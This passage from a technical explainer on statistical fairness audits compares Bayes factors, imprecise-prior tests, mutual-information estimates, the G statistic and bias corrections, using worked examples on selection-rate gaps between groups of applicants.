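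Casella and Berger (1987) object that hypotheses as precise as those Berger and Delampady consider are uncommon. *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?* (2019) also finds that testing an exact value against a vague alternative becomes less useful as samples grow. This objection matters little in an audit of a few hundred records but a great deal in one of a few hundred thousand. A low R also does not show that a gap is small enough to ignore, because support for an exact zero does not establish practical equivalence (*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, 2026). To show that a gap is negligible, an auditor must test it against a stated tolerance.

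### A test that can return "indeterminate"

An auditor can use many priors instead of one and check whether they lead to the same conclusion. *Bayesian Dependence Tests for Continuous, Binary and Mixed Continuous-Binary Variables* (Benavoli and de Campos, 2016) builds a test on this idea, using a set of priors called the imprecise Dirichlet process. For yes-or-no variables, each prior counts as a fixed number of imaginary observations, by default half an observation, and the set includes every possible way of placing that amount in the cells of the table.

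The test uses the quantity

δ = 2 × [P(man, invited) × P(woman, rejected) − P(man, rejected) × P(woman, invited)],

which is zero under independence and positive if men have the higher selection rate. For each prior there is a posterior probability that δ is above zero. The lowest comes from putting the imaginary half-person among rejected men and invited women, and the highest from putting it among invited men and rejected women. With a required probability of 95%, the decision rule is:

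- If both the lowest and the highest probability exceed 95%, declare the variables dependent.
- If only the highest does, return "indeterminate".
- If neither does, declare that the probability of dependence is below 95%.

To test for a gap in either direction, the auditor checks whether the 95% highest-density posterior interval for δ, which contains the most probable values, excludes zero under both extreme priors. With the default prior weight of half a person, the auditor cannot declare dependence from fewer than four observations.

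Benavoli and de Campos give three examples with ten observations each. In the first, all five people in one group had the same outcome, four of the five in the other group had the opposite outcome, and the test detected dependence. In the second, only two of the five in the other group had the opposite outcome, and the result was indeterminate. In the third, the groups were more alike. Two of the four people in one group and four of the six in the other had the same outcome, and the test did not detect dependence.

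They also simulated samples of 20 and 50 observations. In the condition with stronger dependence, the two groups' rates were 33% and 67%. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a test ranks a dependent sample above an independent one (0.5 is guessing). With almost no weight on the prior, the new test did about as well as the standard chi-squared test. It scored 0.74 against 0.76 with 20 observations, and both scored 0.91 with 50.

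On the samples that the new test classified as indeterminate, the chi-squared test scored 0.45 at both sample sizes, no better than guessing. The new test therefore did identify samples on which the usual test was uninformative. But excluding them raised the chi-squared test's score only slightly, from 0.755 to 0.769 with 20 observations and from 0.909 to 0.912 with 50.

For an audit, the main limitation of Benavoli and de Campos's test is its choice of priors. The priors differ only in where they place the equivalent of half a person, which makes almost no difference unless the log is short. In the 60-and-40 table, the probability that men have the higher rate is about 0.998 under all of them. In the log of 10,000 applicants, the 95% interval just excludes zero under all of them, so the test result is dependence, but R under the uniform prior favoured independence by 5 to 1. The two tests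 disagree because none of the priors in Benavoli and de Campos's set assigns positive probability to exact independence. Their test is better understood as a check on whether the direction of a gap is clear, and a negative result from it is not evidence for independence.

### What to disclose, and who should choose

Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, note that guidelines for reporting Bayesian analyses regularly call for a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the Bayes factor under a range of priors. They regard the prior as part of the hypothesis, so a different prior should give a different answer. The analysis shows whether modest changes to the prior would reverse the conclusion. It can take days of computing for complicated models, but their method recovers the Bayes factors for the whole range of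 priors from one extra model fit. For a table of counts, the formula takes a fraction of a second to compute, so an auditor should always report the range.

A report on the 60-and-40 table should give R as 9.4, with uniform priors and fixed group sizes. It should add that R stays between 9.4 and 12.3 when the average gap under dependence is anywhere from 9 to 33 points, and is about 12 with the log-odds prior. Across this range of R, varying the prior odds of dependence from 1:9 to 9:1 gives posterior probabilities from 0.51 to 0.99. For the log of 10,000 entries, the posterior probability ranges from 0.16 to 0.68 even when the prior odds are fixed at 1:1. The auditor should therefore say that the log is inconclusive about dependence, and report the estimated gap of about 0 to 4 points.

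The choice of prior matters in practice when the auditor and the developer want different results. Because of Bartlett's effect, a developer gains from arguing that a biased model would show a huge gap. In the log of 10,000, accepting that argument lowers the probability of dependence from 0.68 to 0.16. The argument also sounds reasonable because the uniform prior is the software default and looks neutral. A claimant's expert would gain from a narrow prior centred on the gap observed in the log.

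The best safeguard is for the auditor or a regulator to fix the priors in writing before anyone sees the decisions, basing them on gaps found in earlier audits of similar models. The developer can submit its own priors at the same stage, and the report can give both results. If both lead to the same verdict, the dispute about priors doesn't affect the outcome. If they don't, the evidence is too weak to overrule either side, and more data or a test against an agreed tolerance would be more useful than further argument.

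A regulator can also limit the effect of the prior by controlling the audit's false alarm rate. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) describes an audit that flags a system when there is at least a 95% posterior probability that its disparity exceeds a threshold. The auditor chooses the threshold by simulating a fair system, so that the audit flags such a system only 5% of the time. That rate holds whichever summary of the posterior the audit uses, as long as the simulations use the same one. An auditor could set a cut-off for R in the same way. The prior would still affect how often the audit catches unfair systems, so a developer would have a reason to argue about it, but neither the developer nor the regulator could use it to change the false alarm rate.

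## What does a mutual-information estimate measure, and how does it relate to the Bayesian test?

Mutual information measures how far the joint distribution of decisions and the protected attribute is from the one that independence would produce. For a table, the definition is

I(A; D) = Σ P(a, d) × ln[P(a, d) / (P(a) × P(d))],

with one term for each cell. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Under independence every fraction equals 1, so every logarithm is zero. Otherwise the sum is positive.

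The auditor doesn't know the true probabilities. The plug-in estimate, written Î below, uses the observed proportions instead. In the log of 200 applicants, invited men and rejected women each make up 0.30 of the total, and rejected men and invited women each make up 0.20. Independence would put 0.25 in every cell, so

Î = 2 × 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.25) + 2 × 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.25) = 0.0201 nats.

The plug-in estimate is almost always above zero, even when decisions are independent of sex, and this bias matters most in small logs.

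### What 0.02 nats means for applicants

Mutual information is also a reduction in uncertainty. Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, H(A) = −Σ P(a) ln P(a). With equal numbers of men and women, the entropy of sex is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Among invited applicants, 60% are men, and the entropy is 0.673 nats. It is the same among rejected applicants, 60% of whom are women. Learning the decision therefore lowers the uncertainty about an applicant's sex from 0.693 to 0.673 nats, and the difference is the mutual information.

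That is a reduction of only 2.9%, but the same table fails the four-fifths rule. An auditor who reports only "0.02 nats" tells the public almost nothing about what happened to the applicants.

The number is small because mutual information grows with the square of the gap. If w is the share of women, s the overall selection rate and Δ the selection-rate gap, then for modest gaps

I ≈ w(1 − w)Δ² / [2s(1 − s)].

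With equal groups and rates near 50%, this is Δ²/2. A gap of 20 points gives 0.02 nats, 10 points gives 0.005, and 2 points gives 0.0002.

Squaring the gap also removes its sign, so the estimate would still be 0.0201 if the model had invited 40 men and 60 women. With more than two groups, a single value doesn't identify which group is worse off, or whether one group or several differ from the rest. The auditor therefore has to publish the selection rates as well.

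### Why raw values from different audits are not comparable

The approximation depends on the group sizes and the overall selection rate, which have nothing to do with how differently the model treats the groups. The table shows this effect, and its last two columns divide mutual information by the entropy of the attribute and the entropy of the decision, respectively.

| Women in the log | Rates for men and women | Gap | I, in nats | I / H(A) | I / H(D) |
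|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% and 40% | 20 points | 0.0201 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 10% | 60% and 40% | 20 points | 0.0073 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 50% | 52% and 50% | 2 points | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 50% | 3% and 1% | 2 points | 0.0027 | 0.004 | 0.027 |

If two employers used the same model and each sex's selection rate was the same at both, the employer with few female applicants would report about a third as much mutual information as the other. A gap of 2 percentage points also gives 13 times as much mutual information when one outcome is rare as when outcomes are evenly split.

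Normalised versions of mutual information are meant to put values on a common scale from 0 to 1. I / H(D) is the share of the uncertainty about decisions that knowing a person's sex removes, and I / H(A) is the share of the uncertainty about sex that knowing the decision removes. *FairTest* (2015), a tool that searches for associations between an application's outputs and protected attributes, divides by the smaller entropy. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) lists other options, including the larger entropy, the geometric mean of the two, and the arithmetic mean, which is the most popular.

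Jerdee and colleagues studied how well algorithms recover known groups in networks, and found that the choice of measure changed which algorithms looked best, partly because the usual divisors depend on the output being judged. The same problem can arise in an audit. Suppose the first and last rows of the table describe two models that screened the same applicants. Dividing by H(D) makes them look almost equally dependent on sex (0.029 and 0.027), although the raw values differ by a factor of more than seven. Jerdee and colleagues recommend dividing by the entropy of the fixed reference labels, which in an audit would be H(A). This is sensible for ranking models on one set of applicants, but it doesn't help compare employers, because H(A) changes with the mix of applicants. No divisor converts the result back into a gap, either.

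They also point out that plain mutual information tends to be higher for labelings with many groups. An algorithm that puts every object in its own group gets the maximum score despite having found nothing. Similarly, splitting men and women further by age and ethnicity can raise the plug-in estimate but never lower it, so values for two groups and for twenty are not comparable either.

### Mutual information as a general fairness metric

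Despite these problems, mutual information has a real advantage over selection-rate gaps, which is that one formula covers any number of groups and any number of possible decisions. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, build a family of metrics on this. Each metric is the mutual information between the protected attributes and a "benefit" variable B, and the choice of B determines the fairness criterion:

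- For demographic parity, B is the model's prediction.
- For equal opportunity, B is the prediction among people whose true outcome is positive.
- For equalised odds, the metric is a weighted sum of the mutual information among people with positive outcomes and among people with negative ones.
- For equal accuracy, B records whether the prediction was correct.

Monnier and colleagues also penalise dependence during training by adding the chosen metric to the quantity that the model minimises. They tried this on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, with eight groups defined by sex, race and relationship status. They also tried it on classifying hair in photographs of celebrities as blond, brown or black, where the strongest penalty cut the mutual information by 96% and accuracy fell by at most 9.1%.

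Before any penalty, the Adult model scored 0.0037 for demographic parity, 0.0029 for equal opportunity and 0.0019 for equal accuracy. Monnier and colleagues compare these values directly and conclude that the model is less biased in accuracy than in its rate of positive predictions. But as they correctly note in a footnote, raw values for different criteria are not generally on a common scale, and they suggest using I(A; B)/H(B) for such comparisons. The ordinary gaps between pairs of groups give better support for their conclusion, because they also show less bias in accuracy than in the rate of positive predictions.

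Their comparison with an earlier method shows that mutual information can also rank models' fairness differently from other measures. On Adult data with 20 groups, at the strongest setting reported, their method had the lower mutual information (0.0045 against 0.0054), but the earlier method had the lower total deviation (0.081 against 0.191). Total deviation adds up how far each group's rate is from the overall rate. A likely reason for the different rankings is that mutual information weights each group by its size, while total deviation counts every group equally. A model can therefore treat a very small group badly and still have low mutual information, which is a serious weakness in an audit meant to protect minorities.

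### What would justify a threshold?

Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, adjust training data so that sex and race can affect outcomes only through legitimate factors. Their method adds a constructed attribute to the data, which they check for independence from sex and race. They describe normalised mutual information below 0.001 as "commonly treated as negligible in practice", without citing a source, and also run a chi-square test in which p-values above 0.01 count as no significant dependence. The attribute passes both checks, with normalised mutual information from about 0.00001 to 0.0005 and average p-values of at least 0.12.

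With equal groups and selection rates near 50%, a normalized mutual information of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3.7 percentage points, which many auditors would accept. But a threshold of 0.001 can miss a much larger gap when one group is small. Suppose women are 1% of applicants, and the model invites 50% of men and 37% of women, which fails the four-fifths rule. The mutual information is 0.0009 when divided by the arithmetic mean of the entropies of gender and decision, which is below the threshold, but 0.006 when divided by the smaller entropy. The result therefore depends on the divisor, which a report may not mention.

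Other fields have conventions that are no better founded. Programs that learn networks of related variables from data also need a cut-off below which they treat two variables as independent. Kitson, Constantinou and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning*, report that researchers may use "an arbitrary small value such as 0.01" or choose the value that gives the best predictions. An auditer who used a cut-off of 0.01 nats would treat rates of 57% and 43% as independent of sex, although those rates also fail the four-fifths rule.

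The defensible way to set a threshold for mutual information is to choose a gap or ratio in selection rates that matters to people and convert it. No single threshold suits every audit. If the groups are equal in size and women are selected at exactly four-fifths of the men's rate, the mutual information is about 0.006 nats when the overall selection rate is 50% and about 0.0003 nats when it is 5%. Auditors have to redo the conversion for every log, so it is usually simpler to state the tolerance as a gap or ratio.

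### The G statistic

The same estimate of 0.0201 nats could come from 200 applicants or from ten. Multiplying the estimate by the sample size gives a measure of evidence.

Suppose the auditor fits two models to the log, using the observed proportions as probabilities. A record with attribute a and decision d has probability P(a) × P(d) under the independence model and P(a, d) under the dependence model. Mutual information is the average of the logarithm of the ratio P(a, d) / (P(a) × P(d)). The average over the n records is Î, so the total is nÎ. For the 200 applicants, nÎ is 4.03, so the data are e^4.03, or about 56, times as probable under the best-fitting dependence model as under the best-fitting independence model.

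Twice this logarithm is the statistic of the classical likelihood-ratio test, known as G or G²:

G = 2nÎ.

If group and decision are independent, G approximately follows a chi-square distribution in large samples, with (g − 1)(k − 1) degrees of freedom for g groups and k kinds of decision. *Non parametric estimation of joint, Renyi-Stallis entropies and mutual information* (2019) uses this result to test independence. In the example, G is 8.05 with one degree of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.0045. Pearson's more familiar chi-square statistic is 8.00.

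Scutari and Brogini (2012), in *Bayesian Network Structure Learning with Permutation Tests*, warn that the chi-square approximation can be poor in small samples and in tables with many sparse cells. As an alternative, they study shuffling the data several hundred or thousand times and counting how often the shuffled data give a statistic at least as large as the original data do. In an audit, this means randomly reassigning the recorded sexes among the applicants.

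The link between G and mutual information also explains how the two checks used by Zheng and colleagues would interact in an audit. For two equal groups with selection rates near 50%, both checks compare almost the same quantity with a cut-off, but the chi-square cut-off shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records. With 1,000 records, selection-rate gaps of up to about 8 percentage points pass the chi-square check, so the 0.001 mutual-information threshold is stricter. Above about 4,800 records, the chi-square check is stricter. With the 32,561 records of the Adult data in their study, only gaps of up to about 1.4 percentage points pass the chi-square check.

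### From the Bayes factor to mutual information

The ratio of 56 is much larger than the Bayes factor R of 14.1 for the same table because the likelihood-ratio test uses the selection rates that best fit the data, while the Bayes factor averages over all the rates the prior allows. Stirling's formula, ln x! ≈ x ln x − x + ½ ln(2πx), makes the difference explicit.

Start from the formula for R with only the total number of records fixed:

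ln R = ln 6 + ln{[(n + 1)!]² / (n + 3)!} + Σ ln(cell!) − Σ ln(row or column total!).

Apply Stirling's formula to the two sums first. Their x ln x parts combine to nÎ − n ln n, and their −x parts leave +n. In the ½ ln(2πx) parts, the four cells and the four totals contribute equal numbers of factors of n, which cancel and leave only the observed proportions. Next, the ratio in curly brackets is close to n!/n in a large log. Its logarithm is approximately n ln n − n + ½ ln(2πn) − ln n. Adding everything up, the n ln n and n terms cancel, and what remains is

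ln R ≈ nÎ − ½ ln n + c,

where c = ln 6 + ½ ln(2π) + ½[Σ ln(cell proportions) − Σ ln(row and column proportions)].

For the 200 applicants, this is 4.03 − 2.65 + 1.28 = 2.66, so R is about 14.3, close to the exact 14.1. The approximation needs reasonably large counts in every cell. If three of five men and two of five women are invited, it gives 1.40, while the exact value is 1.07. It fails altogether when a cell is empty, for example when a fraud detector flags nobody in one group.

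The same steps for g groups and k kinds of decision give

ln R ≈ nÎ − ½(g − 1)(k − 1) ln n + c,

with a different constant. For a table of counts, then, the Bayesian test and the mutual-information estimate draw on the same evidence. The test multiplies the estimate by the sample size and subtracts a penalty that grows with the sample size and with the size of the table. In a log of 200 records the penalty is 2.6 nats for two groups and a yes-or-no decision, but 18.5 nats for eight groups.

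The next table applies the formula to logs that appeared earlier and to one from *FairTest*. *FairTest* simulated an online shop that gives discounts to customers within 20 miles of a competitor's store, and tested whether the price was related to income. The high price went to 6.1% of people with incomes below $50,000 and 5.7% of the rest.

| Log | Î, in nats | nÎ | Penalty | Constant | Approximate R |
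|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 men, 40 of 100 women | 0.0201 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 14 |
| 50 of 100 men, 50 of 100 women | 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.27 |
| 2,600 of 5,000 men, 2,500 of 5,000 women | 0.0002 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.28 |
| Simulated prices, 494,436 people | 0.00005 | 24.9 | 6.6 | 0.6 | 160 million |

The simulated prices have the lowest mutual information of the three logs with a gap, but by far the strongest evidence of dependence. *FairTest* reports a normalised mutual information between 0.0001 and 0.0005 for them, and a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion. An auditor who applied both checks from the data pre-processing study would find overwhelming evidence of an association that is negligible in size.

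*FairTest* uses p-values to discard associations that could be due to chance, then ranks the rest by the lower end of a confidence interval for their strength. In the simulation, this shifted the focus from the whole population to white Californians, among whom 8% of lower-income people got the high price, compared with 4% of higher-income people. The normalised value for that group was between 0.005 and 0.020. A Bayesian auditor could follow the same procedure with R in place of the p-value.

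### The penalty as the cost of describing the table

Information theory offers a concrete way to understand the penalty. Jerdee and colleagues explain mutual information as the amount of information saved when sending one set of labels to someone who already knows another set. Suppose the auditor sends the 200 decisions to a colleague. The auditor first sends the number of invitations, from 0 to 200, and then identifies which list with that total is correct. This takes 203.5 bits in total. If the colleague already knows each applicant's sex, the auditor can send the numbers of invited men and invited women separately, which leaves fewer possible lists. This takes 200.3 bits in total.

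Knowing the applicants' sexes saves 3.24 bits, and 2^3.24 is 9.4, the Bayes factor for this table when the group sizes are fixed. The two match because, with uniform priors on the counts, the formula for Jerdee and colleagues' "reduced mutual information" is the logarithm of R for fixed group sizes. Unlike the standard definition of mutual information, theirs includes the bits needed to send the counts themselves. They fit the priors to the data, so their software will give somewhat different numbers. The result favors dependence only if knowing the sexes saves more bits on the individual decisions than the extra bits needed to describe two selection rates instead of one.

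An auditor who switches from a fixed total to fixed group sizes, or from one smooth prior to another, changes the constant in the formula but not nÎ or the penalty. This is why the results for the four sampling plans don't converge as the log grows.

Dropping the constant gives a simple rule for large logs, which is to declare dependence if

Î > (g − 1)(k − 1) ln n / (2n).

Suzuki proposed this rule in 1993 for deciding which variables in a network to connect, in work now available as *A Construction of Bayesian Networks from Databases Based on an MDL Principle* (2013). *An Estimator of Mutual Information and its Application to Independence Testing* (2016) argues that in large samples the rule picks the hypothesis with the higher posterior probability, because the prior odds then have a negligible effect. In a small log, the missing constant can reverse the result. If the model had invited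 58 of the 100 men and 42 of the 100 women, Î would be 0.0129, just under the cut-off of 0.0132, and the rule would favour independence, even though the exact R is 3.3 in favour of dependence.

Unlike 0.001 or 0.01, this cut-off is derived, and it accounts for the size of the table. In a log of 32,561 records with a yes-or-no decision, it is 0.00016 nats for two groups and 0.0011 nats for eight. But it marks the point where the data begin to favour dependence, whether or not that dependence matters. With two equally sized groups and rates near 50%, the cut-off corresponds to a gap between the groups of about 16 percentage points in a log of 200 people and 0.4 points in a log of a million.

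## How does sample size affect the two statistics?

The plug-in estimate depends only on the proportions in the log, so it is the same for 40 applicants as for 2,000 if the selection rates are the same. The Bayes factor also depends on the number of applicants. In the table, the selection rates stay at 60% for men and 40% for women, the groups are equal in size, and only the total number of applicants changes. R is calculated using the uniform prior with only the total fixed, and the posterior is calculated using even prior odds.

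| Applicants | Plug-in estimate, in nats | Estimate after bias correction | R | Posterior probability of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.0201 | 0.0076 | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.0201 | 0.0151 | 2.6 | 0.72 |
| 200 | 0.0201 | 0.0176 | 14.1 | 0.93 |
| 2,000 | 0.0201 | 0.0199 | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ | almost 1 |

With 40 applicants, the log has barely changed the probability of dependence, but an auditor who saw only the plug-in estimate could not tell. *Distribution of Mutual Information* criticises the estimate for this and proposes calculating a posterior distribution for mutual information instead. An auditor can get a rough version from the selection-rate gap. With 40 applicants, the 95% range for the gap runs from 10 percentage points in women's favour to 50 in men's, which corresponds to mutual information of 0 to 0.13 nats. The range narrows to 0.002 to 0.057 nats with 200 applicants and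 0.012 to 0.030 nats with 2,000.

### Why the plug-in estimate is too high

Suppose a model's long-run selection rate is 50% for both sexes. In a log of 100 men and 100 women, the observed gap will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 7 points. Gaps favouring men and gaps favouring women cancel out on average, so the observed gap is unbiased. But mutual information is about half the squared gap, and squares are never negative, so they don't cancel. The average squared gap is 0.07², or about 0.005, so the plug-in estimate averages about 0.0025 nats even though the true value is zero.

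Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the general formula from entropy. Mutual information equals H(A) + H(D) − H(A, D), where the last term is the entropy of the attribute and the decision taken together. Chance tends to make observed proportions more uneven than the true ones, which lowers entropy. For a variable with m categories, the plug-in entropy is too low by about (m − 1)/(2n) on average. With g groups and k kinds of decision, H(A, D) has gk categories and therefore the largest error. Subtracting it makes the estimate too high by

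[(gk − 1) − (g − 1) − (k − 1)] / (2n) = (g − 1)(k − 1) / (2n).

With 24 groups, two decisions and 500 people, the bias is 23/1,000, or 0.023 nats, so a perfectly fair model would typically appear more dependent on the protected attribute than the model with rates of 60% and 40%.

The same formula holds approximately when the variables are dependent. Bâ's example is a table of three age classes and four classes of insurance claim, with a true mutual information of 0.0097 nats. With 100 policyholders, the bias is 0.03 nats, about three times the true value.

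The bias is also larger for equalised odds than for demographic parity. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) applies the formula separately to each outcome group, meaning the people with the same true outcome, then weights each result by that group's share of all people. A smaller outcome group has a larger bias but a smaller weight, and these cancel, so every outcome group adds (g − 1)(k − 1)/(2n). With two possible outcomes, the total bias is twice that for demographic parity.

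### Three ways to correct it

The usual remedy is the Miller–Madow correction, which subtracts (g − 1)(k − 1)/(2n) from the estimate and gives the corrected values in the table above. If the model invites 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, the corrected estimate is −0.0025, even though mutual information can't be negative. The auditor should still report the negative estimate, because replacing negative values with zero would bring back some of the bias.

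Subtracting a constant doesn't reduce the scatter of the estimates. Bâ recommends the corrected estimate for tests of independence, to avoid false positives, but also proves that the correction doesn't change the test's result if the cut-off moves by the same amount. The standard chi-square test already allows for the bias, so the correction's benefit is in measuring the strength of dependence. Bâ's threshold of 500 observations for using either estimate is also too low. In the insurance example, the bias with 500 policyholders is 0.006 nats, still about 60% of the true value.

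The correction also fails when many cells are nearly empty. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), which estimates mutual information in neural networks, reports that in its sparsest tables the correction averaged 3.7 bits and pushed some estimates as low as −3.2 bits. An analyst can at least tell that these negative estimates are wrong, because mutual information is never negative. Three more elaborate corrections also failed in those tables, but less obviously.

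The auditor can replace the formula with a permutation baseline. This means shuffling the recorded sexes, as in Scutari and Brogini's permutation test, and averaging the resulting estimates. Shuffling doesn't change the group sizes or the number of invitations, so the average shows how much apparent dependence chance produces in a table with these totals. For the 60-and-40 log of 200, the average is about 0.0025, which matches the formula. The two can differ in a sparse table, where the baseline is preferable.

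Scutari and Brogini also test a shrinkage estimate, which mixes the observed proportions with equal proportions in every cell. The data determine the weight on the equal proportions, which is 0.37 for the 60-and-40 log. Shrinkage cuts that log's estimate from 0.0201 to 0.0079 nats, a drop of 0.0122, which is far larger than the bias of 0.0025. In their simulations of a network with 37 variables, shrinkage brought the reconstructed network closer to the true one with samples of 10 to 50, where most tables would have been sparse. An auditor with two groups and a few hundred records does not have sparse tables, and would understate the dependence by using shrinkage.

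### How large an estimate has to be

The next table gives the plug-in estimate needed to exceed the average under independence, to get a p-value below 0.05, or to reach a posterior probability of 0.5 or 0.95. It assumes two equal groups, an overall selection rate of 50% and the same prior as before. Brackets show the corresponding selection-rate gap in percentage points.

| Applicants | Average under independence | p = 0.05 | Posterior of 0.5 | Posterior of 0.95 |
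|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0025 (7.1) | 0.0096 (13.8) | 0.0068 (11.6) | 0.022 (20.7) |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 (3.2) | 0.0019 (6.2) | 0.0021 (6.5) | 0.0051 (10.1) |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 (1.0) | 0.00019 (2.0) | 0.00033 (2.6) | 0.00062 (3.5) |
| 100,000 | 0.000005 (0.32) | 0.000019 (0.62) | 0.000044 (0.94) | 0.000074 (1.2) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000005 (0.10) | 0.0000019 (0.20) | 0.0000056 (0.33) | 0.0000085 (0.41) |

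All four cut-offs fall as the number of applicants grows, so no fixed number of nats can serve as a test for dependence. An estimate of 0.002 nats is less than chance alone would produce on average with 200 applicants, roughly neutral evidence with 1,000, and overwhelming evidence of dependence with 10,000.

As the sample grows, the Bayesian cut-offs fall more slowly than the one for the p-value. In a log of 200 applicants, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a posterior probability of dependence of 0.64, which still favors dependence, but more weakly than many readers would expect from a "significant" result. Above about 660 applicants, the same p-value corresponds to evidence for independence. The posterior probability of dependence is then 0.20 with 10,000 applicants and 0.025 with a million.

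With more groups, the mutual information estimate must be larger to be statistically significant. In a sample of 500 people, a p-value below 0.05 requires an estimate above 0.004 nats for two groups and above 0.035 nats for 24 groups.

### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

A p-value can be low enough to reject independence even when the posterior probability strongly favours it, a conflict called the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. It can arise, for example, when a model invites 50.5% of men and 49.5% of women, with equal numbers of men and women in the sample.

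| Applicants | p-value | R | Posterior probability of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 40,000 | 0.046 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 0.0016 | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| 200,000 | 0.000008 | 185 | 0.995 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻²³ | 2 × 10¹⁹ | almost 1 |

With 40,000 applicants, a conventional test rejects independence, but the Bayesian test favours it by about seven to one.

Bartlett's effect, given by R ≈ (s/τ) × exp(t²/2), causes the conflict and makes it grow with the sample size. A p-value depends only on t, the gap divided by its standard error s. R also depends on s/τ, and s shrinks in proportion to 1/√n while τ, the width of the prior, stays the same. For a given p-value, a log 100 times as long therefore has an R one tenth as large. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* calls s/τ the "Ockham factor" and points out that it does not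 depend on the prior odds, so an auditor can't remove the effect by changing the prior probability of dependence.

Robert (2013) repeats Lindley's illustration in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*. With normally distributed data, a p-value of 0.05 and 16,818 observations, a frequentist can be 95% confident that the null hypothesis is false, while a Bayesian who began with even odds is 95% sure that it is true.

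Robert doesn't regard this as a contradiction, since a p-value and a posterior probability measure different things. He also objects to holding t constant as the sample grows. If the decisions depend on sex, t will increase without limit and both methods will eventually detect the dependence, as they do in the table. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) makes the same point.

This is a good answer for a single log that keeps growing, but a regulator compares logs of very different lengths. A p-value of 0.05 reflects a gap of about 14 points for an employer with 200 applicants, but only 0.2 points for one with a million. A rule that treats these gaps alike makes little sense. The cut-off for the p-value could fall as the log grows, and Robert notes that frequentist theory itself suggests this. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) finds that the cut-off for the test statistic that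 minimises the average loss from errors rises with the logarithm of the sample size. Under the uniform prior, the evidence starts to favour dependence at 2.1 standard errors with 1,000 applicants and at 3.3 with a million, whereas a conventional test uses 1.96 for both.

*Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) proposes priors for which R doesn't depend on the sample size. These priors are a poor fit for audits because auditors know from earlier cases how large gaps tend to be in percentage points. With any fixed prior based on that knowledge, R at a given p-value falls as the sample size grows.

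Jeffreys expected serious conflicts to be rare. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* quotes his advice that, when a very large sample shows a small departure, "internal correlation should be suspected and tested". This matters for audits because every formula so far assumes that the rows are independent. If 4,000 people each applied ten times and the model gave each person the same answer every time, the log would have 40,000 rows but only 4,000 people's worth of information. Accounting for this would raise the p-value for the one-point gap from 0.046 to about 0.5.

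With a million independent applicants, the paradox disappears, and both methods show that dependence is practically certain. The gap in rates is still one percentage point, so an auditor who reported only the posterior probability would make this model look worse than the one with rates of 60% and 40% in a log of 200.

### Evidence for independence accumulates slowly

If both sexes have the same observed selection rate of 50%, R is about 3.8/√n, so halving R requires four times as many applicants. When there is a real gap, the evidence grows exponentially with n.

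| Evidence | Applicants needed if the rates are 60% and 40% | Applicants needed if both are 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 1 in favour of the correct hypothesis | about 220 | about 5,100 |
| 100 to 1 | about 310 | about 141,000 |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes exactly equal rates in the log, which even a model with equal long-run rates will rarely produce. With chance differences included, an auditor of such a model would need about 8,000 applicants for a 50% chance of reaching odds of 19 to 1. Errors in the recorded attribute would increase the number of applicants needed to detect a real gap.

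The asymmetry comes from the prior under dependence. As *A Bayesian One-Sample Test for the Mean of Functional Data* (2026) explains for a similar test, a smooth prior gives weight to effects arbitrarily close to zero, and data from a model with no effect can never fully exclude them. A log of 5,000 entries may rule out gaps above a few points, but it provides almost no evidence against a gap of a tenth of a point, and the dependence hypothesis includes gaps of both sizes.

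An auditor could make evidence for independence accumulate faster by using a prior that gives almost no weight to gaps near zero. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) reports that with certain priors of this kind, evidence for a true null hypothesis grows exponentially in √n. But such a prior in effect treats very small gaps as independence, and stating a tolerance would make that choice more explicit.

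Under this prior and even odds, a firm with 200 applicants can't get a probability of dependence below 0.21, the value calculated earlier for identical selection rates. Every firm this small would therefore fail a requirement to show a probability below 0.05, even if its model were perfectly fair.

### Small intersectional groups

An audit may need to consider combinations of attributes, since a model can treat Black women badly without treating women or Black people badly overall. These intersectional groups quickly become small as attributes are added. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) counted the people in each group of the Adult income data in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*. When the data is divided by gender alone, the smaller group has 9,216 people. Adding nationality, coded as US or other, reduces the smallest group to 963, and adding race as well reduces it to 5.

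A single statistic for the whole table can miss severe treatment of one group. Suppose the model invites 10 of 20 applicants from each of 23 groups, but only 2 of 20 from a 24th. The plug-in estimate is 0.0148 nats, below the 0.024 expected by chance, and the p-value is 0.92. With uniform priors and fixed group sizes, R favours independence by about 3 billion to one.

That extreme result arises because the dependence hypothesis gives every group its own unrelated selection rate. It predicts rates scattered from 0 to 100%, so 23 identical rates are strong evidence against it. If the auditor had named the group in advance and compared it with everyone else, the plug-in estimate would be the same, because merging groups with identical rates loses no information. But with only two groups in the table, the p-value would be about 0.0002 and R would be 206 in favour of dependence.

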